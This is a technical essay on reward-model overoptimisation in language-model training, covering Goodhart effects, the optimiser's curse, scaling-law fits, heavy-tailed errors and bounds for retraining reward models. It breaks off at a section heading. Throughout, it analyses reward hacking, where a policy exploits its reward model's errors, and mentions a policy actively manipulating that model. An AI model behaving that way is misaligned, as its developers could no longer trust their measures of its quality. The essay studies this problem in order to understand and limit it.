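Researchers call an input adversarial if someone has searched for it to make a network fail. Overrated responses can be adversarial in this sense even though nobody is trying to fool the reward model, because reinforcement learning searches for high scores, whether or not they are deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reserve the term "adversarial Goodhart" for the stronger case where the policy actively manipulates the reward model. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

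Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy has sampled. A batch of 1,000 responses has about a 63 per cent chance of including type B, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion will probably never come up unless training first makes it more likely by rewarding similar ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a good example of a reward-model error that hardly matters for training. They ran a search algorithm directly on the input tokens of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to find any string with a high score. The best string they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the language model they used as the reference policy, so sampling would never produce it. Even a policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference policy, and its average reward would be less than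 0.03 higher.

A more capable policy might reach more errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective leads to catastrophe when the system is extraordinarily competent, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Gao and colleagues had found no sign of such an effect between policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. When optimised against the same reward model, both policies reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence, and the gap between learned and true reward was nearly the same. But they compared only two sizes, both small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about whether a much stronger policy would reach more errors.

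### The optimiser's curse

Type B is a systematic flaw, but selection would produce overestimates even if the reward model had none. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are unbiased with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment from picking that option is 0.85. This bias comes entirely from choosing the highest estimate. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation.

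For language models, the simplest case is best-of-n sampling. The reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The network doesn't change, but the procedure as a whole is a new policy. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its divergence from the reference policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

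The gain in score depends on the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that this expected maximum is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that bound as n grows.

Suppose that the true reward and the reward model's error are independent, and that both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The response that wins then has these averages:

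| n | Divergence, at most (nats) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

In the table, half of each winning score is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the best, gives a general formula for the overestimate: (1 − h²) · σ times the expected maximum. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. In the table, h² is one half and σ is √2.

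The paper also considers a single harmful change, with a true effect of −e and a measurement error of standard deviation e. If the system keeps the change only when the measured effect is positive, the error averages 1.53e in the cases where it keeps the change. The measured effect in those cases is therefore an average gain of 0.53e, although the change actually causes a loss of e.

When the errors are measurement noise, retesting the winner on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate of its quality. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so finding its error requires a different judge.

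In the table, the true reward lags behind the learned reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues prove the general version of this. If the true reward is normal with mean 0 and the error is independent of it and also normal with mean 0, then among responses with a learned reward of r̂ the average true reward is r̂ times

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

The fraction is positive, so more selection always helps. The optimiser's curse therefore explains why a policy earns less true reward than predicted, but not why it gets worse. In the two-type example, the policy gets worse because the overrated responses are the bad ones. Best-of-n sampling picks type B whenever at least one of the n responses is type B, which happens 10 per cent of the time with n = 100 and 63 per cent with n = 1,000. The true reward drops from 0.5 to 0.45 and then to 0.18.

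The example also shows why the divergence formula is only an upper bound. At n = 1,000 it gives 5.91 nats, but the actual divergence is 3.71, because the example has only two types of response.

### Overoptimisation curves

Studying this with real reward models requires measuring the true reward of many responses, and paying people to judge them all is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, which could score every response during optimisation. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model of the GPT-3 family against each small reward model, using best-of-n sampling with n as high as 60,000 and reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

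The learned reward kept going up, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, and with gold scores shifted so that the initial policy has an average of 0, they fitted

- R = d(a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- R = d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a measures how much early optimisation helps, and b measures how fast the benefit wears off. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

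These formulas were chosen because they fit the data, and they weren't derived from a theory. However, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small values of d.

b varied more regularly with the size of the reward model than with anything else. In reinforcement learning, a could be held constant across sizes, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More data also helped, but less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but a single pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher score.

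Gao and colleagues suggest that independent noise accounts for part of a, and that b mostly reflects samples leaving the reward model's training distribution. Their example of the latter is also a reward model that keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The paper also prints the answers with the highest learned reward for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The reward curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts.

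Divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-n sampling stays near the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended, so reinforcement learning diverged much further from the initial policy to reach the same gold reward. When the gold reward was plotted against the learned reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. An amount of divergence that is safe for one method is therefore not necessarily safe for another. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

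The gold model is also a learned network, and its errors count as true reward in these experiments. If a small reward model shares an error with the gold model, a policy can exploit that error without lowering its gold score. The curves might therefore understate how serious the problem would be if real people judged the outputs.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. It's therefore safer to rely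 on the rise and fall than on the exact formula.

### Low training error, high regret

Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best available policy's. In the two-type example, the best policy always writes type A and gets a true reward of 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest learned reward always writes type B and gets a true reward of 0, so its regret is 0.5. If type B were a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the training error would be one in a million, but the regret would still be 0.5. If optimisation is unrestricted and the reward model can be wrong about rare responses, a nonzero training error, however small, does not guarantee a good policy.

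With a penalty, training error matters, but only weakly. If type B has probability ε under the reference policy, it makes up more than half of the optimal policy's responses once β falls below 0.5 / log((1 − ε)/ε). This threshold is 0.072 when ε is one in a thousand and 0.036 when ε is one in a million, so cutting the training error by a factor of a thousand lets the developer reduce β by only about half.

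*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a treatment can have any strength between 0 and 1. The historical data cover that range evenly, and an analyst fits a straight line through the origin to the outcomes. The average squared error on these data can be arbitrarily small, yet an analyst who relies on the line chooses the maximum strength, where the actual benefit is zero. The usual precautions of random assignment and sample splitting don't prevent this. The result depends on misspecification, because a straight line can't represent what happens near the maximum. Like the two-type example, the construction proves that low error and high regret can occur together, but it doesn't show that they often do.

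Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no policy can improve on the reference policy by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

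The part of the bound that depends on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can at most find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant ones, so the expected maximum of a sample appears again. The bound suggests letting the divergence grow like log(pM), which is the same slow growth as in the two-type example. Beyond that point, the policy moves further but the data can't help it improve.

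Similar texts tend to be of similar quality, and a reward model is useful because it generalises from one to another, so the assumption of independent rewards is unrealistic. The predicted growth still matched the experiments well. A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold reward. For the smallest reward model, log M alone fit almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. In either case, returns to data diminish quickly.

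These experiments selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had already written, so they provide little evidence about a policy that training has moved much further away. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) instead trained the policies in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models were language models that chose the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels and rated the results. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reward models that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. But when the reward models judged a policy's own stories during training, those that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

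With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the direct judge reached a gold Elo rating of 961, computed from wins and losses in pairwise contests. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge also reasoned but had received no special training. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than their more accurate, fully trained versions.

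The reasoning may not have caused this result, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model agreed with readers' votes on only 79 per cent of held-out pairs, and a smaller follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set. Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding about size.

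### Heavy-tailed errors

In the two-type example, the reward model overrates type B by only 1. Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when a reward model overrates a few responses by enormous amounts, which depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove in their first theorem that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

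The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the chance of a score above it to c/t, which raises the average score by about c or more. The resulting divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which such scores have become more likely. For example, take c = 10 and suppose the chance of exceeding x is originally 1/x³ (a heavy tail). With a threshold of 1,000, such scores must make up 1 per cent of responses, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, they must make up one in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding x is originally e^(−x) (a light tail), the divergence is about 10 nats at either threshold.

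A KL penalty doesn't prevent such a policy, because the divergence that β multiplies is close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny divergence also means that the average true reward can barely change. The policy then has a huge learned reward but is no better than the reference policy, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. To apply the theorem to language models, they assume that each token is added to the end of the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold in the standard pipeline. The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality.

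The heavy-tail assumption is doubtful. A model with a limited response length can only write finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed, though they could behave that way over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models then in use, Starling and a smaller one. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model but were ambiguous on random text. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal. Capping the reward removes the problem, but it also removes any incentive to pursue large gains that are real. The theorem proves only that a bad policy exists. Reinforcement learning would have to sample extremely rare responses to find it, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to reach a different policy.

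They prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. An unlimited true reward is an idealisation. Without it, the covariance rule still gives the weaker conclusion that relaxing the penalty can't make the policy worse when the error is independent. In that case, the covariance between true and learned reward equals the variance of the true reward, which is never negative.

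Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the errors are independent of the true reward is unrealistic. Assuming only that the errors average zero at every level of quality isn't enough. In their example, the true reward is standard normal. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but its errors on responses between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly every response with an extremely high score is then a mediocre one with a large positive error, and the average true reward can't get much above 1, however high the score threshold.

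If the errors have light tails and do no harm when independent, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not. The 2022 data from Gao and colleagues fit that alternative poorly. With normally distributed scores, the learned reward from best-of-n sampling grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, and heavy tails would make it grow faster. Gao and colleagues found growth roughly proportional to the square root, and slightly slower than that for best-of-n sampling.

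## Does reward-model error grow with the length of the task?

In the two-type example, each response gets a single score and its length makes no difference. An agent that fixes software might instead take a hundred actions and get a score for each. A cloned policy's loss can grow with the square of the number of actions, but errors in scores don't build up this way, at least while the policy stays fixed.

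### Errors in scores add up

Take a fixed policy π that makes T decisions per episode. Each decision has a true reward r(s_t, a_t) and a learned reward r̂(s_t, a_t), and a return is the average total over an episode. Since both returns are averages over the same episodes,

|learned return − true return| ≤ T · ε_π,

where ε_π is the average size of the reward model's error per decision on the policy's own samples. The derivation needs only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If ε_π is 0.001, the returns differ by at most 0.1 over 100 decisions and 0.2 over 200. The real gap may be smaller, because some errors cancel.

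The growth is linear because a wrong score does not itself change the next state. A wrong steering decision moves the car to a different place, but if the reward model gives 0.9 to a decision that deserves 0.2, the car ends up in the same place as it would with the correct score.

Reinforcement learning theory has a standard result of this kind, the simulation lemma, for engineers who learn both the rewards and a model of how states change. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it for rewards of at most R_max that lose value by a factor γ per step, which makes 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. If the learned reward is never off by more than ε_R, and the predicted distribution of next states is never off by more than ε_P, the estimated value of any policy is off by at most

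ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · R_max / (2(1 − γ)²).

Only the transition term contains the square of the effective horizon. If R_max = 1, both errors are 0.001 and the effective horizon is 100, the reward term is 0.1 and the transition term is about 5. Doubling the effective horizon to 200 raises them to 0.2 and about 20.

The proof in *On Training in Imagination* (2026), which covers deterministic environments, explains the difference by splitting the error at each step into two parts: the reward model's error in the predicted state, and the difference in true reward between the predicted state and the real one. The second part can grow as the predicted path drifts away from the real path. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is not severe by comparison, and gives the quadratic term as the reason some researchers use a learned model for fewer than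 ten steps at a time. The contrast may be smaller than the lemma suggests. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that the usual bounds are loose at long horizons because they handle compounding transition errors badly.

For a language model the dynamics are known, so there is no transition error and only the linear term remains.

However, changing what ε measures can turn a quadratic bound into a linear one without improving any policy. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) prove that an imitation learner whose rewards match the expert's to within ε per step, measured on the learner's own episodes, loses at most an amount proportional to εT. A learner that matches long-run action values to within ε on the expert's states can lose an amount proportional to εT². The cloned driver that goes wrong on the first of 100 decisions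 in one drive out of ten has an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states, but loses an average of 0.1 per step on its own drives. Its average loss per drive is 10, which is 0.001 × 100² on the first measure and 0.1 × 100 on the second.

The linear bound for reward models has the same limitation. In the comparison with a good policy π_c, the two reward errors contribute at most T(ε_c + ε_π̂) to the shortfall, where ε_c and ε_π̂ are the average errors per decision on samples from π_c and π̂, respectively. The original training data does not ensure that ε_π̂ is small.

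### How length comes back

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its density ratio is the product of their density ratios. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 1.05 times as likely, the whole response becomes 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,300, times as likely. A 400-token response becomes about 300 million times as likely. With a training error of 0.001, the bound C(π) · ε from the largest density ratio is 17.3 at 200 tokens. If no single error exceeds 1, that bound is useless.

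The response with the largest ratio may be one that the policy never writes, however. Suppose that each of the 200 tokens is a choice between two words, which π_ref picks equally often, and that training makes the policy favour one of them. The largest ratio then belongs to the response with the favoured word in all 200 places. Direct calculation gives these values:

| Chance of the favoured word | Largest density ratio | Coverage coefficient | Divergence (nats) |
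|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 17,300 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 2,550 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10¹² | 16.5 |

The shift in the first row is mild as measured by the coverage coefficient, which averages the ratio over the policy's own responses. But the coefficient is a product over tokens, so doubling the length squares it, while the divergence is a sum over tokens and only doubles.

A bound based on divergence therefore grows more gently. Let Δ be the range of the reward model's error, from its largest underestimate to its largest overestimate. Pinsker's inequality says that two distributions with a divergence of KL nats assign probabilities to any event that differ by at most √(KL/2). It follows that

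|mean error under π − mean error under π_ref| ≤ Δ · √(KL/2).

The bound limits the change in mean error to 0.35Δ in the first row of the table. The change can never exceed Δ, so the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 2 nats. At 10 nats, which Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n sampling, the bound is 2.24Δ. If the policy diverges by 0.001 nats per token, the bound is 0.32Δ at 200 tokens and becomes uninformative at 2,000.

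When every step has its own score, error can again grow quadratically with length, because differences between policies also change which states they visit. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the mismatch between the policy that generated a batch of samples and the policy that trains on them. If the two policies' probabilities for the next token never differ by more than ν in total, the distributions of text they have produced by token t differ by at most (t − 1)ν. Summing such differences over a sequence of T tokens gives the classical error bound, which grows with T². For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, this bound is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. A bound that grows with T^1.5 gives 35. A third, which is linear in T, gives 8.2 if the whole sequence diverges by only 0.01 nats.

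Li and colleagues assume that the reward is correct, but the same counting applies to a reward model's errors. Suppose no error exceeds 1, and let ν measure how far the policy has moved from π_ref at each step. By step t, including the choice of action, the average error has risen by at most tν. The total error over the episode is then at most

T · ε + ν · T(T + 1)/2,

where ε is the average error on π_ref's samples. With ν = 0.001, the second term is about 5 for 100 steps and 20 for 200, much like the cloned driver's loss. Here, though, ν measures a change in the policy and not a rate of mistakes. The loss only grows this fast if the policy keeps departing from π_ref throughout the episode and the reward model is badly wrong about most of the new states. A reward model that generalises well keeps the total close to Tε.

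Policy changes early in a response matter most because they affect all the text that follows. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a weight for each token proportional to the number of tokens that follow it, which implies tighter limits on policy changes near the start.

### One score per response or one per step

In the standard pipeline, the reward model scores each finished response once, so there are no step errors to add up. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that language-model training often estimates a single advantage (how much better than expected an outcome was) for the whole sequence. A longer response gives the policy more places to depart from π_ref, but it still receives only one score.

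How fast the loss can grow with task length also depends on the scale of the reward. In Foster and colleagues' account of the older cloning analysis, the loss is at most on the order of R · T times the error rate, where R is the largest total reward and T is the number of steps. This bound is quadratic in T if each step can earn up to 1, since R then equals T, but linear if the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, since R is then 1.

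Scores for individual steps could give more precise guidance, but labelling every step is expensive. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask what a developer loses by labelling only outcomes. Their method fits a step-level reward model so that its scores add up to the observed total for each trajectory. If the true totals lie between 0 and 1 and the class of candidate reward models contains the true reward, the gap between learned and true return for a policy π is at most of the order of

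T^1.5 · √(C_sa · log |𝓡| / n).

Here n is the number of labelled trajectories, 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward models, and C_sa is the largest density ratio for any single state and action. Earlier analyses used the ratio for a whole trajectory, which can be exponentially larger. For example, a robot might pass through 200 gates, each with a left and a right opening that lead to the same spot. If a policy raises the chance of going left from 50 to 52.5 per cent at every gate, the ratio for any single choice is at most 1.05, but the ratio for the route that goes left every time is 1.05^200, or about 17,300.

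A reward model fitted only to totals could overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount. Jia and colleagues show that such errors are limited at states that appear often in the data. Trajectories with many different beginnings and endings pass through such a state. If the error varied a lot between beginnings, the endings couldn't cancel it every time, and some totals would be wrong. States where large errors can go undetected must therefore be rare in the data, and a new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often.

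This advantage disappears for ordinary text. The state is everything written so far, so two responses never reach the same state once they differ, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C_sa then essentially reduces to the ratio for the whole trajectory. The advantage might remain for an agent whose step reward depends only on the current state of a codebase, since many sequences of edits can produce the same code. But the theorem would need a reward model that ignores how the agent reached that state.

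In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more exactly how many trajectories are needed to learn from outcome labels. If each of T steps can earn up to 1, their algorithm needs on the order of C_sa · T⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best total, and no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. With a reward label at every step, the known lower bound is on the order of T³/ε². The extra factor of T appears even in a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so it comes entirely from compressing T rewards into one number. Pairwise preferences have the same leading rate as numerical outcome labels, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

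To come within a tenth of the maximum total, a developer must set ε to 0.1T, which makes the number of outcome labels required proportional to T². A task twice as long then needs four times as many labelled trajectories, provided that C_sa stays the same. Although the number of labels needed grows quadratically, the errors of an existing reward model still add up linearly.

Outcome labels can be much worse than step labels, even on a short task, when the form of the reward is difficult to learn. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner collect its own trajectories and find that outcome labels are usually worse by only about a factor of T. But they also construct a two-step task with d reward parameters in which outcome labels require a number of episodes exponential in d, while step labels need about d²/ε².

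Developers can also obtain step scores by running a policy many times from each intermediate point and recording how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy works as a step reward, because its sum over an episode is the improvement over that policy. Their bound on the loss from errors in the learned advantages is proportional to T and to the square root of a density ratio. Using action values without subtracting the value of the state can lead to a worse policy.

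### When every step has to succeed

In a long agent task, one bad action may ruin the result. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99 per cent of the time. On average, 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37 per cent. A policy that maximises the sum of its step scores can therefore score very well and still fail most of the time, even if every step score is accurate.

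Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory earns 1 only when all T steps succeed, learning from outcome labels can require a number of trajectories proportional to 2^T, which is about a billion at 30 steps. This is because only an exponentially small share of trajectories have informative labels. The result holds even with deterministic transitions and good coverage of individual steps (a C_sa of at most 2). An agent that already succeeds at 95 per cent of its steps would complete a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time, so its labels would be far more informative than in this worst case.

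Emadi reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much the final outcome reveals about each step. In this model, every later step makes good and bad earlier steps harder to tell apart, and the signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps before the outcome. In an illustrative 50-stage factory process where each stage preserves 85 per cent of the signal, 10,000 finished items provide usable information about only the last 47 stages or so. At 90 per cent, they could provide it for 72 stages, more than the process has, so testing the finished items is enough. Checks at intermediate stages restart the decay. Emadi places this setting outside the one that Jia and colleagues analysed, because the density ratio here grows exponentially with the horizon.

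Both results concern how hard it is to learn accurate step scores. Once a reward model has them, it can multiply them to score the whole task, and the error in the product is at most the sum of the step errors, because the scores are all between 0 and 1. For example, if the model's estimate of whether each step succeeded has an average error of 0.001 on the policy's own samples, its estimate of whether all 100 steps succeeded has an average error of at most 0.1.

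### A loop across updates

In some systems, a score affects the next state. A search procedure may generate several next steps and continue from the one with the highest learned reward, or an agent may read a judge's verdict before it acts again. The bound T · ε_π still limits the gap between the system's learned and true returns. But a wrong score now leads to a wrong action, so the system's loss relative to an identical one with correct scores can compound within an episode, as it does for the cloned driver.

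In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score has its effect later, through training. An overrated response raises the chance of similar responses, so the next batch contains more of them, and the reward model overrates those too. In the two-type example, suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its learned reward, a common idealised rule that Ren and Xie also use with their estimated action values. Suppose also that the step size makes the odds of the overrated type B double at each update. Type B's share of the samples then grows from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent after 5 updates, 51 per cent after 10 and 97 per cent after 15. The reward model's average error on the current samples rises from 0.001 to 0.97, although the reward model does not change.

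This growth is exponential at first and levels off once nearly every response is type B. It depends on the number of updates and the step size, and would be the same for responses of ten tokens or ten thousand. As with the cloned driver, an error changes later inputs in a way that produces more error, but this happens from one policy update to the next rather than from one decision to the next within a drive.

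Fresh labels can break the loop if they come from samples that expose the reward model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a learner that repeatedly fits a reward model to all its outcome labels, then plans optimistically as if that model were correct. In a case they construct, the learner gets stuck in a region where new trajectories provide no information about the reward model's mistake, and it can't escape however many samples it collects. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value function jointly, so any reward model that fits the labels well remains a candidate.

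## Can refreshing the reward model restore a linear error bound?

A frozen reward model's training error can stay at one in a thousand while the policy learns to write little except the responses that the reward model overrates. DAgger dealt with the same kind of problem in the cloned driver by asking the expert for labels wherever the learner went. A developer can do something similar for a reward model, by collecting rewards on the current policy's samples and retraining. Round n has four steps:

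1. Optimise a policy, π_n, against the current reward model, r̂_n.
2. Collect samples, half by running π_n and half from a fixed exploration distribution ν, and label each one with its reward.
3. Add the new labels to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the reward model on the whole collection, which gives r̂_{n+1}.

The exploration samples, which might be recordings of an expert, are needed because the policy stops writing responses that the reward model underrates. Labels on the policy's own output would therefore never correct those underestimates.

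Language model developers already use a loop much like this one. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes it as fitting a reward model to human preferences, updating the policy against that model, and sampling new pairs of responses from the updated policy. The paper gives Claude and the Llama models as examples of systems where the loop has worked. The loop has no separate exploration distribution, so new kinds of response usually appear only through the policy's own randomness.

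### Deriving the bound

Suppose for now that every label gives the true reward exactly. An episode has T decisions, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and V(π) is the average total for policy π. Write e_n(π) for the average size of r̂_n's error per decision on samples from π. The three-way split of the loss for a frozen reward model works in every round, so for a comparator π_c,

V(π_c) − V(π_n) ≤ T · e_n(π_c) + o_n + T · e_n(π_n),

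where o_n is the optimisation error, the amount by which π_n falls short of π_c according to r̂_n.

Nobody labels samples from the comparator. But if the comparator is at most C times likelier than ν to produce any given state and action, its error is at most C times the error on the exploration samples, which we can write as e_n(ν). The largest density ratio between two distributions is never below 1, so multiplying the last term by C as well can only loosen the bound. This gives

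V(π_c) − V(π_n) ≤ o_n + CT · [e_n(ν) + e_n(π_n)] = o_n + 2CT · ℓ_n.

Here ℓ_n is the average of the two errors, which equals r̂_n's average error on the samples the developer labels in round n.

The developer fits r̂_n before those samples exist, then optimises a policy to score well on it. Each reward model's error is therefore measured on the policy that exploits it. That error may be large in any single round, but a no-regret learner can keep the average down over many rounds. Let ε be the average error, over the samples from all N rounds, of the best single reward model in the class, chosen in hindsight. The learner's regret, γ_N, is the amount by which the average of ℓ_1, …, ℓ_N exceeds ε, and for a no-regret learner it goes to zero as N grows. As with DAgger, this holds even against an adversary, so it covers a policy that exploits the current reward model's mistakes.

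Averaging over the rounds, with ō for the average optimisation error, gives

average loss ≤ ō + 2CT(ε + γ_N).

The learned policy's density ratio no longer appears in the bound because half of the samples labelled in each round now come from that policy. The bound for a frozen reward model used the ratio to extend the training error to samples that nobody had labelled.

The remaining bound is linear in T as long as C, ε and γ_N don't grow with T. C, the comparator's ratio, is 1 at any length if the exploration data are recordings of the comparator itself, but it can grow very fast with length if the data come from a policy unlike the comparator. The ε in this bound may also be larger than the training error of a frozen reward model, because one model has to fit both the exploration data and the samples of every policy in the sequence.

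The even split is a convenient choice. If a share α of the samples comes from exploration, the factor 2C becomes the larger of C/α and 1/(1 − α). With C = 5, an even split gives a factor of 10, and raising the exploration share to five-sixths lowers the factor to 6. Cutting the share to 1 per cent raises it to 500, because the reward model could then be badly wrong about good behaviour with little effect on its measured error.

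### A worked example

Take T = 100, ε = 0.001 and C = 5, with perfect optimisation and a learned policy whose density ratio is 1,000. The frozen bound is

100 × (5 + 1,000) × 0.001 = 100.5.

No policy can lose more than 100, so this bound guarantees nothing. If ε is the same for the refreshed reward model, its bound is 2 × 5 × 100 × (0.001 + γ_N), or 1 + 1,000γ_N. With negligible regret, the average policy would lose at most about 1 out of a possible 100.

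Getting to negligible regret can take a very long time. Ross and Bagnell give 1/√N as the general rate at which no-regret algorithms improve. With γ_N = 1/√N exactly, the bound is as follows:

| Rounds | Bound on average loss |
|---|---|
| 4 | 501 |
| 100 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 |

After four rounds, the bound is about five times the frozen one and equally useless. It first drops below 100 at round 103.

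Regret can fall at roughly 1/N if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. Squared error can have this property, but the bound uses the average absolute error, which can be as large as the square root of the mean squared error. Even if the best reward model has no error, a mean squared error of 1/N only guarantees an average absolute error of at most 1/√N.

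The analysis so far assumes that the developer can measure each round's error exactly. With m labels in each of N rounds, the finite-sample argument of Ross and colleagues adds √(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)) to the average error, and the resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million labels in total and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.0024, which adds 2.4 to the bound in the example. That addition is the same for a million rounds of one label each as for a hundred rounds of ten thousand, but the regret term adds 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. According to the theory, a developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore retrain as often as possible.

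### Why the worst case is a poor forecast

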